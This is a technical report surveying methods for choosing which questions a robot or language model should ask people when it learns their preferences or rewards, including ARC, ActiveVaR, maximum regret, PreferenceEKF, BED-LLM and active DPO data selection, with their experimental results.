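Cui and Niekum tested ARC only in simulation, without human participants. In every experiment, a program that knew the true reward function labelled each action by comparing it with the optimal policy. The same program produced the noisy labels. They planned a detailed study in which people would teach a mobile robot by cutting up and labelling its trajectories, and noted that they would first have to design an interface.

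Unlike random noise, such a study would test ARC's assumption that the labels within a trajectory are independent once the reward function is known. A person who labels segments makes only a few decisions. If they place a cut one step late, they mislabel only the action at the boundary, but if they overlook a bad stretch, they mislabel all of it. They may also mark a whole stretch as bad because it ended badly, although most of its actions were right. In the last two cases, the robot counts one misjudgement as several separate pieces of evidence.

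People's preference for a few large segments would also make some labellings much more likely than others. Only 58 of the 256 ways to label eight actions need two cuts or fewer. A robot that modelled this preference could predict the cuts better and draw a weaker conclusion when several neighbouring actions receive the same label.

The evidence from people is indirect. Cui and Niekum say that a 2012 study by Cakmak and Thomaz on how robots can ask good questions partly supports asking for labels instead of demonstrations. The later comparison by Brown and colleagues again used simulated gridworlds. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left testing INQUIRE with people to future work.

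No published study appears to have tested ARC with people who divided the trajectories into segments and labelled them themselves, so its accuracy at predicting human critiques is unknown. Callaghan's study with eleven people comes closest, but each teaching session had only ten questions, most of which asked for other kinds of answer, and people gave each critique as a single verdict on the whole trajectory.

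## Learning the reward or improving the behaviour

ARC's last question on the 5 by 5 grid improved the robot's behaviour but hardly reduced its uncertainty about the reward. An answer can also remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the robot does, which is the main objection to choosing questions by expected information gain.

Suppose every route from the cupboard to the table crosses a rug. The person is equally likely to mind this or not. Separately, they want the vase in the centre of the table with probability 0.8 and by the window with probability 0.2. The robot can ask about the rug or about where to put the vase, and the person always answers correctly.

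There are four possible reward functions but only two behaviours to choose from, because the robot has to cross the rug either way. Information gain measures how well a question distinguishes between reward functions, whether or not they lead to different behaviour. The question about the rug scores 1 bit and the question about the place scores 0.72 bits, so the robot asks about the rug. Whatever the person says, the robot still takes the vase to the centre, with a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking about the place would have removed that risk. With ten unavoidable features like the rug, the robot would ask ten useless questions before the useful one.

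*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot collecting food for a person has time for only four steps, so only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs only the person's ratings of the apple and the corn. Common active learning methods would ask about all four foods.

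Evidence from a standard test, the Driver task, supports the claim that many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting driving clustered around a few values. The experiment doesn't show how many questions information gain wastes, which depends on whether the uncertain features are also the ones that affect the robot's choices.

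Ideally, the robot would score a question by how much it expects the answer to improve its behaviour. Expected myopic gain, the rule that Cohn and colleagues adapted for action queries, does this one question at a time. If the right place for the vase is worth 1, the rug question scores 0 and the place question scores 0.2. But to compute these scores, the robot has to find a new best policy for every possible answer to every candidate question, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

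### Asking where the robot could do worst

Brown and colleagues proposed ActiveVaR, which looks for the state where the robot's current policy could do worst. VaR stands for "value at risk", a term from finance for a loss that outcomes exceed only rarely. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot samples reward functions from its belief and adopts the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For every state s and every sampled reward function R, it computes the policy loss from that state onwards.
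3. For each state, it sorts these losses and takes a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile.
4. It asks about the state with the highest quantile and updates its belief with the answer.
5. It stops when the quantile is below a threshold ε in every state.

In the vase example from the start of this report, after one answer with β = 2, the robot assigned a probability of 0.66 that the person wants the vase in the centre and 0.34 that the person is happy with any place. The robot plans to carry the vase to the centre, which loses nothing in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 0.1. If ε is 0.15, the robot would stop asking about this state even though it is still unsure what the person wants.

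This threshold is easier to set than the number of bits that would justify a minute of the person's time. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the value of the best policy, so that a designer can ask for a policy within, for example, 5% of the best. But the percentile ignores how bad the losses beyond it are, so a 4% chance of smashing the vase has no effect on the 95th percentile, however much the person values the vase.

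Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem of unavoidable features on a grid with coloured cells. They compare ActiveVaR with the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues, which picks the state where the best action is most uncertain. Both rules first picked the same state in the bottom right corner. The entropy rule then picked another state next to a blue cell, although the robot couldn't avoid blue from any of the rightmost states. ActiveVaR instead picked a state next to a yellow cell.

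To ask for a critique, ActiveVaR shows a trajectory that starts in the worst state and follows the robot's current policy. ARC reduced policy loss more per question in the comparison on 8 by 8 grids, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each trajectory. ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds, so it was about 86,000 times faster. The paper's conclusion gives the speedup as only "three orders of magnitude". ARC repeats its inference for each possible label, while ActiveVaR reuses Q-values the robot has already computed. Few people would wait 14 minutes for each question, so ActiveVaR is far more practical in a live session.

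ARC may have learned more per question because, unlike ActiveVaR, it predicts the person's labels. ActiveVaR finds a place where the robot could be badly wrong, but it doesn't check whether the robot would learn what to do instead from a label there.

ActiveVaR was also only slightly better than random questions on these grids. Brown and colleagues think this is because the features were so dense that almost any question was informative. In a test with sparse features, random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case policy loss below 0.01.

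### Comparing the best trajectories

Wilde and colleagues had the person compare two trajectories, each of them the best under some plausible reward function. Their rule, maximum regret, picks the pair for which a mistake would be most costly. The regret of a trajectory ξ under a reward function R is the share of the achievable reward that the robot would miss:

Regret(ξ, R) = 1 − R(ξ) / R(best trajectory under R).

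If ξ₁ is the best trajectory under R₁ and ξ₂ is the best under R₂, the pair's score is

P(R₁) P(R₂) [Regret(ξ₂, R₁) + Regret(ξ₁, R₂)].

Before the first question in the vase example, each reward function has a probability of one half. Setting the vase down at the edge has a regret of 1 if the person wants it in the centre, and carrying it to the centre has a regret of 0.1 if any place will do. The pair therefore scores 0.25 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.275. Two reward functions that differ only about the rug have the same best trajectory and score zero, so the robot never asks a question to distinguish them.

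Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with the information gain rule from *Asking Easy Questions* in three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. They measured how far the learned behaviour fell short of the best, as a fraction of the best. In the last column, an answer is correct if it picks the trajectory the simulated user truly prefers.

| Task | Maximum regret | Information gain | Mean probability of a correct answer (regret / information gain) |
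|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, four features | Faster from question 2 to 8 | Slightly better on the last two questions | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Driver with extra features | Error close to zero by question 8 | Little progress after question 6, median error about 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.92 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Nearly all runs at zero error after 5 questions | Mean error still about 0.15 at question 8 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

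In the basic Driver task, information gain found more accurate weights than maximum regret, but the car drove no better. In the mobile robot task, the two rules learned the weights equally badly, yet maximum regret usually found the best path. These results are good evidence that more accurate weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for better behaviour.

The questions were also easier to answer, although the rule isn't designed to make them so. Two trajectories with high regret usually differ a lot in reward, so the simulated user rarely confused them. Wilde and colleagues did not test this with people.

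Maximum regret, like ActiveVaR, doesn't involve predicting the answer. Lindner and colleagues kept the prediction but changed what the robot tries to learn about. Their algorithm, IDRL, first finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then chooses the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference. The penalty for crossing the rug is part of both totals and cancels out, so asking about it gives no information about the difference.

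In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 answers about the reward, IDRL's policy loss averaged 2.4, compared with 13.3 for information gain about the reward and 11.8 for random questions. With a four-legged robot, the losses were 2.2, 17.2 and 15. The other methods' questions covered the whole corridor, including stretches not yet relevant to improving the policy, while IDRL's questions started near the starting point and moved further along as the robot did. In Driver, however, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. IDRL also took about 40 hours to run in the corridor tasks, compared with two to three hours for the other methods.

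### Choosing what the reward functions should agree on

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a measure f(R, R′) that is high when two reward functions agree in the relevant way. For example, f could be 1 if both lead to the same best behaviour and 0 if they don't. The robot then asks the question with the highest expected value of f, where R and R′ are drawn at random from the robot's belief after it hears the answer.

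Computed directly, this would require a new belief for every possible answer. Bayes' rule turns it into a formula that uses only the current belief:

Score(Q) = Σ_a [Σ_R Σ_R′ P(R) P(R′) P(a | Q, R) P(a | Q, R′) f(R, R′)] / P(a | Q),

where P(a | Q) is the predicted probability of answer a to question Q. The robot samples reward functions once, computes f for each pair, and uses the results for every candidate question.

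The rug example shows how much depends on f:

| | Information gain | Chance of agreeing on the exact reward function | Chance of agreeing on the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | – | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| After asking about the rug | 1 bit | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| After asking about the place | 0.72 bits | 0.50 | 1 |

Choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about the rug, which suits a designer who cares about the exact reward function. If the designer cares about behaviour instead, the robot should ask about the place.

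Information gain is itself a special case of the formula. Let f be log₂ P(R | a, Q), the logarithm of R's probability after the answer. Since this doesn't depend on R′, the sum over R′ is just P(a | Q), which cancels the denominator and leaves

Σ_a Σ_R P(R) P(a | Q, R) log₂ P(R | a, Q) = −Σ_a P(a | Q) H(R | a, Q).

The right-hand side is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the answer is the same for every question, so the question with the highest score also has the highest information gain. In this special case, though, f measures agreement only in a loose sense, because it depends on only one of the two reward functions.

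Ellis and colleagues tried three measures for comparing two reward functions. The log-likelihood measure checks whether one gives a high probability to the choices the other would favour. EPIC is a distance that ignores certain changes to a reward function that don't affect the best policy. The ρ-projection compares how strongly the two favour each trajectory in a given set.

In all three experiments, the robot learned a reward from comparisons in one setting, and the researchers tested it in another. Simulated users picked the better option about 95% of the time.

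| Learned from | Tested on | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trajectories with 15 random features | Trajectories with ten of the features clustered near −1 or 1 | 50 | Log-likelihood and ρ-projection beat information gain, and each did best on its own measure |
| A Sawyer robot arm positioning a spoon to feed a patient | The same task with a Jaco arm | 100 | All three rules beat information gain on all three measures |
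| Reddit comments on veterinary questions | Reddit comments on philosophy | 50 | Log-likelihood and ρ-projection beat information gain, and log-likelihood did best on both measures |

The largest improvement over information gain was 85%, but the tests favour the new rules. Each rule was built to do well on one of the measures used to judge it. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection rules can also use examples from the setting where the robot will work, which information gain cannot, so part of the improvement may come from that extra knowledge. None of the measures is policy loss, so the results don't show directly that the robot behaved better.

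### Showing behaviour the robot expects to be good

A robot can also be confident and wrong. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed an algorithm called ReQueST with this in mind. It first learns how its environment works from random behaviour. It then invents trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and their average prediction determines the reward. ReQueST uses four selection rules in turn, each of which produces its own trajectory:

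- **Uncertainty:** show behaviour on which the networks disagree most.
- **High predicted reward:** show behaviour the robot considers excellent, so that the person can refute it.
- **Low predicted reward:** show behaviour the robot considers terrible, to collect examples of unsafe states.
- **Novelty:** show behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

A robot that chooses questions by information gain would rarely ask about behaviour it is already confident the person will call good, because it expects to learn almost nothing from the answer. This is the right choice if the robot's belief is sound. But neural networks can make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar states, and a robot that looks for the highest predicted reward will tend to find those states.

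This happened in a simulated navigation task. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal region. The robot inferred that positions further in that direction were also good. Its first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner, well past the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. Without that correction, the robot might have headed for the corner instead of the goal.

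ReQueST was also much safer in this task. At test time, the robot started near a trap that it had been unlikely to reach during training. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Two methods whose questions were limited to states the robot had visited learned about none of the unsafe states, and their robots failed 75% of the time. Much of this advantage came from ReQueST's questions not being limited to visited positions on the map, but the selection rules also helped, since ReQueST learned faster than a method that used questions about random positions.

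Reddy and colleagues tested the rules by removing one at a time. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty rule hurt performance. In a car racing game, removing the low-reward rule hurt performance most. These tests therefore support showing highly rated behaviour less than the example of the corner does. When the navigation robot started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse.

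### When it helps to know the reward itself

The question about the rug is useless only in this house. If the robot moves to another house where one route crosses a rug and another doesn't, the answer will determine which route it takes. A robot that chooses questions by information gain can prepare for any later task without knowing in advance what it will be. Lindner and colleagues concede that IDRL, which is designed for a single environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward function that works in others.

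For comparisons, information gain can also be computed without a planner, because the robot only has to compute the rewards of the trajectories it might show. ARC doesn't share this advantage, since it needs a planner to compute Q-values. Computing maximum regret requires finding the best trajectory for every sampled reward function, which can be hard. In Driver, the optimiser used by Wilde and colleagues sometimes returned poor trajectories, so they checked its results against a stored set.

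Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, simulated a robot exploring places such as coral reefs. The robot could send only a few of its images to a scientist, who marked each one as interesting or not. When it sent the image whose label was expected to improve its route the most, it collected up to 17% more reward per mission than with the next-best rule. However, it learned the scientist's interests more accurately when it chose images by information gain. Jamieson and colleagues recommend information gain for training before a mission and the route-based rule during one.

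Knowing the reward more accurately doesn't guarantee better behaviour on new tasks. Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates of the reward weights for each of 40 simulated users and tested them in five new Driver scenarios. Errors in behaviour during training had a correlation of 0.92 with errors in the new scenarios, compared with only 0.28 for errors in the weights. Nearly perfect weights led to the best behaviour everywhere, but ten questions were usually too few for either selection rule to get that close. In the mobile robot task, neither kind of error predicted performance on new routes, because each route depended on different parts of the map.

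So the reply is strongest when the robot's future tasks are unknown and the person can answer many questions. If the designer has examples of the future tasks, a rule like the one from Ellis and colleagues can use them.

More recently, *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied which rewards a learner needs to know when it has a large store of recorded behaviour but a budget for labelling only some of the states with rewards. The learner treats missing rewards as zero. The simplest strategies choose states using information such as how often each one appears in the data, without predicting the labels. A greedy strategy adds one state at a time, choosing the one that most improves the resulting policy. With 100 states and a budget of ten, this takes at most 1,000 trials, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take about 17 trillion. The greedy choice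 was often close to the best set, but it requires an accurate measure of how good each trial policy is, which a robot learning from scratch doesn't have.

The most valuable labels either guided the learner along the best trajectories or helped it recover from mistakes. Rules that compare only the best trajectories from one starting point, such as maximum regret, may miss the second kind, because those trajectories may never pass through the states a robot reaches after a mistake. ActiveVaR can cover these states if the designer includes them among the possible starting points.

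## Neural networks and language models that predict the answer

Most of the methods so far treat the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. With so few weights, a random walk over them gives a good sample of the belief about the reward. But somebody has to choose the features, which is hard when the robot sees camera images or when the behaviour to judge is a paragraph of text. A neural network can learn suitable features from data, but it has many more weights, which makes the belief harder to sample.

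Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used small reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. For a state described by 17 numbers, such a network has 5,377 weights. Reward models for text are far larger. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train all the weights on pairs of responses that people have compared.

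Random walks work badly with so many weights. A large random change to thousands of weights almost always makes the network fit the person's answers worse, so the walk must take a very large number of tiny steps. Plausible weights may also lie in many separate regions, and the walk may never leave the first one it finds. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief is simpler, but it needs a number for every pair of weights to record how they vary together. That takes 29 million numbers for the small network above and a trillion for a network with a million weights.

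### Several networks in place of a belief

Computing expected information gain requires only a sample of plausible reward functions. Several networks that all fit the answers so far can serve as that sample. The system averages their predictions to get the predicted answer and computes the gain as before.

An ensemble is the most direct way to get such a sample. The system trains several networks on the same answers, each from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where the answers determine the reward and to differ elsewhere. The table shows what five networks might predict about three pairs of trajectories:

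| Pair | Probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, by network | Predicted answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 bits |
| 2 | 0.58 from all five | 0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.007 bits |

A popular shortcut, called disagreement, scores a pair of trajectories only by how many networks favour each one. Pairs 1 and 3 get the same score because the networks split three to two on both, although an answer about pair 3 would reveal almost nothing.

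Ensembles take a lot of computation because the system has to retrain every network as answers arrive. Dropout needs only one network. The system switches off a random part of it at each training step and each time it predicts, so the remaining parts act as a slightly different network each time. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found dropout approximates the true belief poorly.

Two other methods apply Bayesian inference to a trained network. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian distribution on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (LLMCMC) runs a random walk over the final layer's weights and keeps the other layers fixed.

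### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian belief but lets the weights vary in only a few directions. It works as follows:

1. The person answers eight comparisons. The system trains one network on them in 420 small steps and saves the weights at 200 points along the way.
2. It finds 200 directions in which the saved weights varied most. From then on, 200 numbers z determine the whole network through θ = Az + θ\*, where θ contains all the weights, θ\* is the trained network and the columns of A are the directions.
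3. It forms a Gaussian belief over z, which takes about 40,000 numbers instead of 29 million.
4. It draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network, and uses their predictions to compute the gain of the candidate comparisons. It asks the one with the highest gain.
5. It updates the belief with the new answer and returns to step 4.

The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something hidden, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is z and each answer is a measurement. The mean μ of the belief moves according to

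μ_new = μ + K(y − ŷ),

where y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the predicted probability that they do. K, the Kalman gain, sets how far each number moves. To compute K, the filter replaces the curved choice formula with a straight line whose slope is proportional to ŷ(1 − ŷ). The slope is steepest when the answer is a toss-up and almost flat when the network is confident.

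As a result, the filter reacts weakly to surprises. Suppose the only unknown is the difference in reward between two trajectories, and the filter uses Zhou and Biyik's noise settings. An answer to an evenly balanced question moves the estimate by 0.12, while an answer that the network gave a 1% chance moves it by 0.01. An exact Bayesian update would move the estimate about twice as far for the surprising answer as for the answer to the balanced question. Zhou and Biyik chose the noise setting to prevent mistaken answers from causing large updates, but it also slows learning when a correct answer contradicts a confident belief.

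Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour that includes simulated running, maze navigation and a robot hand twirling a pen. After the eight initial comparisons, each system asked for 60 more comparisons of 50-step trajectory segments. A simulated user answered according to the choice formula with β = 7, which made roughly 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. They then measured how well each learned reward predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons, and averaged the results over the whole run to give credit for faster learning.

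| Method | Source of the sampled networks | Advantage of chosen over random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead, both with chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | Gaussian belief over 200 directions | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | 100 random selections from one network | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
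| Laplace | Gaussian belief around the trained weights | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| LLMCMC | Random walk over the last layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and roughly matched LLMCMC, which took 780 minutes compared with PreferenceEKF's 12. PreferenceEKF is fast because each update uses only the newest answer, while the other methods process all the answers again.

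The third column gives less support to choosing questions carefully. Choosing questions helped the ensemble a great deal, but PreferenceEKF did not do significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones. The averages also imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions was 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones, so in these tasks improving the belief helped more than improving the questions. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement, or with the entropy of the predicted answer, PreferenceEKF did no better with chosen questions than with random ones.

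More accurate rewards also made little difference to behaviour. Robots performed about equally well whichever of the five methods their reward came from, and their performance was close to that of robots trained on the true reward. In another test, with labels from several human annotators, none of the methods predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as today's language models.

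### A language model as the user model

A system with a language model can ask about anything it can put into words, instead of only asking a person to compare two trajectories. It can use the same model to estimate how someone with particular preferences would reply, so the designer doesn't need a formula for the replies or a set of earlier conversations to train on.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, built such a system for online shopping. A customer wants one of ten similar products, such as ten phone cases, and the system has to find out which:

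1. It treats each product as a hypothesis about what the customer wants and gives all ten the same probability.
2. GPT-4 reads the product descriptions and the conversation so far, then proposes eight yes/no questions.
3. For every product and question, GPT-4 judges which reply is consistent with the product's description.
4. The system adds up the probabilities of the products that fit "yes" to get the predicted answer, and computes each question's expected information gain.
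5. It asks the best question, discards the products that don't fit the reply, and starts again from step 2.

In this user model, a customer who wants a given product always answers a question the same way. The gain therefore equals the entropy of the predicted answer, and the best question comes closest to splitting the list in half. If five of the ten cases are waterproof, asking about waterproofing gains 1 bit. If only one is pink, asking about pink gains 0.47 bits.

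Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on 150 shopping tasks with real product listings. GPT-4 also simulated the customer, and its instructions specified which product the customer wanted. They compared the system with GPT-4 prompted to act as a seller and with ReAct, a method that prompts the model to reason about what to ask before asking it. The system found the right product more often after three questions than either baseline did after four. Three yes/no replies can sort ten products into at most eight groups, so no method could pick the right one more than 80% of the time after three questions.

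The test was favourable, though, because GPT-4 supplied both the replies and the predictions. A real customer might misread a product description or not care about the feature being asked about. A single unexpected "no" would then permanently remove the right product from the list.

### Allowing for uncertain replies

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, let the language model give a probability for each reply instead of a firm yes or no. They illustrate the difference with the game 20 Questions, where the system has to guess a person. It already knows that this person is male and was born in the 20th century. The numbers are invented for the illustration:

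| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the person were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal resembles trajectory Y in the earlier four-trajectory example, because the answer would be hard to predict even if the system had identified the person. A user model that allows only firm replies would have to assign each candidate a made-up musical taste, and might then rate the question highly.

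BED-LLM also has no fixed list of products to start from, so the language model has to propose candidate hypotheses. The simplest method is to show it the conversation and ask for candidates that fit. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and that it narrowed its proposals to a few candidates too soon. Both problems worsened as the conversation went on. BED-LLM therefore asks for a varied batch of candidates and checks each one against every earlier answer. It discards a candidate if the model gives any of those answers too low a probability under that candidate, and assigns equal probability to the rest.

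Language models cause a further difficulty because their probabilities don't obey Bayes' rule. A system could ask the model for a hypothesis and then for the reply it implies, or for a reply and then for the hypothesis it suggests. The different ways of calculating information gain agreed earlier because the order makes no difference when the probabilities are consistent, but with a language model they can give different scores to the same question. BED-LLM always predicts replies from hypotheses, because it is usually easier to assign probabilities to short replies than to everything a person might want.

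Across several language models and types of target, BED-LLM's success rate in 20 Questions averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than that of a model simply prompted to ask questions. It was more than double the prompted model's rate in over half of the setups and never lower. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations, including when one model chose the questions and a different one answered them. That is a harder test than the shopping study, where GPT-4 did both.

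More recent systems apply the idea to requests that users have not fully explained. *CLAIM* (2026) measures uncertainty about the final response instead of about the user. Several language models answer the request, and the system groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. For each possible clarifying question, it simulates a reply, has the models answer again, and measures how much the entropy falls. Because it simulates only one reply per question, the estimate can be misleading when some possible replies are more useful than others.

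*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that also estimates how good its response would be if it answered immediately. It gives each interpretation of the request a weight, rates the same response under each interpretation, and takes the weighted average. If the likelier of two interpretations has a weight of 0.9, and a response is worth 1 when it fits the right interpretation and 0 otherwise, answering now is worth 0.9. A question that revealed the right interpretation could add at most 0.1, so it would be worth asking only if the user's effort in answering it counted for less than that. Like expected myopic gain, this approach values a question by how much it improves the outcome.

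### Do simulated people answer like real ones?

Most of these tests used language models in place of people, so their value depends on how closely the models match people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two directly. 451 people took part in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer, for example with an order. Then 31 language-model simulators took the customers' place.

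The simulators were too cooperative. They wrote in similar styles and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback, while people's judgements varied across eight aspects of quality.

Telling a simulator to be less patient doesn't seem to solve this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reviews a Google study, ConvApparel, that collected 4,146 conversations between people and clothes-shopping assistants. One of the study's simulators had instructions to quit if it became too annoyed, but it still behaved unrealistically. In RealUserSim, another study in the review, identical instructions had very different effects on different language models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites other comparisons in which tests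 with simulators hid differences between demographic groups and poorly estimated how well an assistant served real users.

These findings make it likely that the question-asking systems would need more questions with real people than with simulated ones, but they don't show how many more. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* points out that the earlier studies measured how users communicate and feel, not what they decide, and that the 451 participants were playing roles. Someone who follows a script also knows what they are supposed to want. To choose questions, a system needs the probability that a person with certain wishes will say "yes" to a certain question. A simulator could estimate this probability correctly even if it gets the person's tone wrong.

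An overly cooperative user model would overestimate how informative questions are. If it assigns a 98% probability to a correct reply, a question that separates two equally probable hypotheses has a predicted information gain of 0.86 bits. If real people reply correctly 80% of the time, the true gain is 0.28 bits.

### Choosing preference data to train a language model

Developers also collect preferences on a large scale to train language models, and choosing the right pairs of responses could save them many labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists ten works from 2023 to 2025 on how to choose these pairs.

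In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such selection helps in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They used an online version, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges were other AI models, including GPT-5.

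Choosing pairs did not significantly improve the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of the model before DPO. It also made each round of choosing pairs and updating the model take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need, so almost any pair of their own responses provides a useful signal.

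Their selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain what to write. Among the responses to those prompts, it then picked the pairs with the largest difference in reward, as implied by the model being trained. If that reward follows the usual choice formula, these pairs have the most predictable labels. A difference of 3, for example, means a 95% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, so the label can provide at most 0.28 bits. The study is good evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by expected information gain, which it did not use.

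Selection did help prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with random pairs, some runs damaged the model's general abilities. Its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, with large differences between runs. With selected pairs, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

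*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports more success with a rule that selects pairs by difficulty, measured by the implied difference in reward. In 88% of cases, models trained with DPO on the selected pairs did better than models trained on the full dataset. But this method filters pairs that already have labels, so it can save training time and remove unhelpful examples without reducing the number of questions people have to answer.

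### Choosing what to show an expert

In *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), a language-model agent attempts a task, such as writing a database query, and an expert explains what the agent should do differently. Because expert feedback is scarce, SynAct chooses which of the agent's decisions to show the expert.

The agent attempts each training task eight times. Where several attempts reach the same state and then take different actions, SynAct calculates how much information the choice of action provides about the final outcome. If four attempts take one action and end in one result, and the other four take another action and end in a different result, the decision scores 1 bit. If all eight end in the same result, it scores zero, however much the actions varied. SynAct identifies decisions that matter to the outcome, on the assumption that an explanation will be useful there, but it does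 not predict what the expert will say.

The expert sees the selected decisions from all the tasks together and writes a rule of two to four lines. When the agent fails a new task in a way that matches the mistake the expert described, it tries again with the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 took the expert's place in the experiments, which covered four benchmarks and four agent models. One round of feedback raised accuracy in all 16 combinations, by an average of 8.3 points.

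Liu and colleagues compared four selection rules: SynAct's score, random choice, variation in the action alone, and a version of the score that considers only success or failure. In an early experiment with eight combinations, SynAct's score came first in all eight. It raised accuracy by 12.5 points on average, compared with 8.2 for random choice and just under 7 for each of the other two rules. In the final experiment, with all 16 combinations, one round of feedback raised accuracy by 6.6 to 7.6 points under every rule, and the differences between rules were not statistically significant.

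Liu and colleagues explain that one kind of mistake often dominates a benchmark, so any selection of decisions will reveal it. On the database task, the expert wrote the same advice under all four selection rules. The expert also saw a decision from almost every task, so the selection rule could mainly change which moment of a task the expert saw. In one example, 49 of the 50 training tasks supplied a decision, and the expert saw all 49.

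Liu and colleagues argue that selection matters more when the expert helps with one task at a time, because a badly chosen decision then wastes the whole consultation. On a customer service benchmark, they sent the expert the same tasks under two selection rules and changed only which decision the expert saw. Across three agent models, the agent then solved 24 of 138 tasks when they chose the decision by SynAct's score and 14 when they chose it by variation in the action.

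The wider results are less convincing. Liu and colleagues report that SynAct was the best way to allocate the expert's help in 15 of 16 combinations, but that count includes a version that also had the rules from training. Without those rules, SynAct's score did better than variation in the action in seven combinations, worse in eight and equally well in one.

### When random choice is hard to beat

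Random questions do well when the most useful information is common. If a mistake appears in 30% of an agent's tasks, ten randomly chosen tasks will include it 97% of the time. If it appears in only 1%, they will include it about 10% of the time, and a rule that can find it helps much more. The shopping game and 20 Questions are closer to the second case, because few possible questions would split the remaining candidates evenly and the best one changes after every reply.

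A selection rule also needs predictions that are better than guesses, and these are hardest to make at the start, when the system has the most to learn. A system with a poor belief may keep asking about whatever its networks happen to disagree on. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, dropout did slightly worse with questions chosen by information gain than with random ones.

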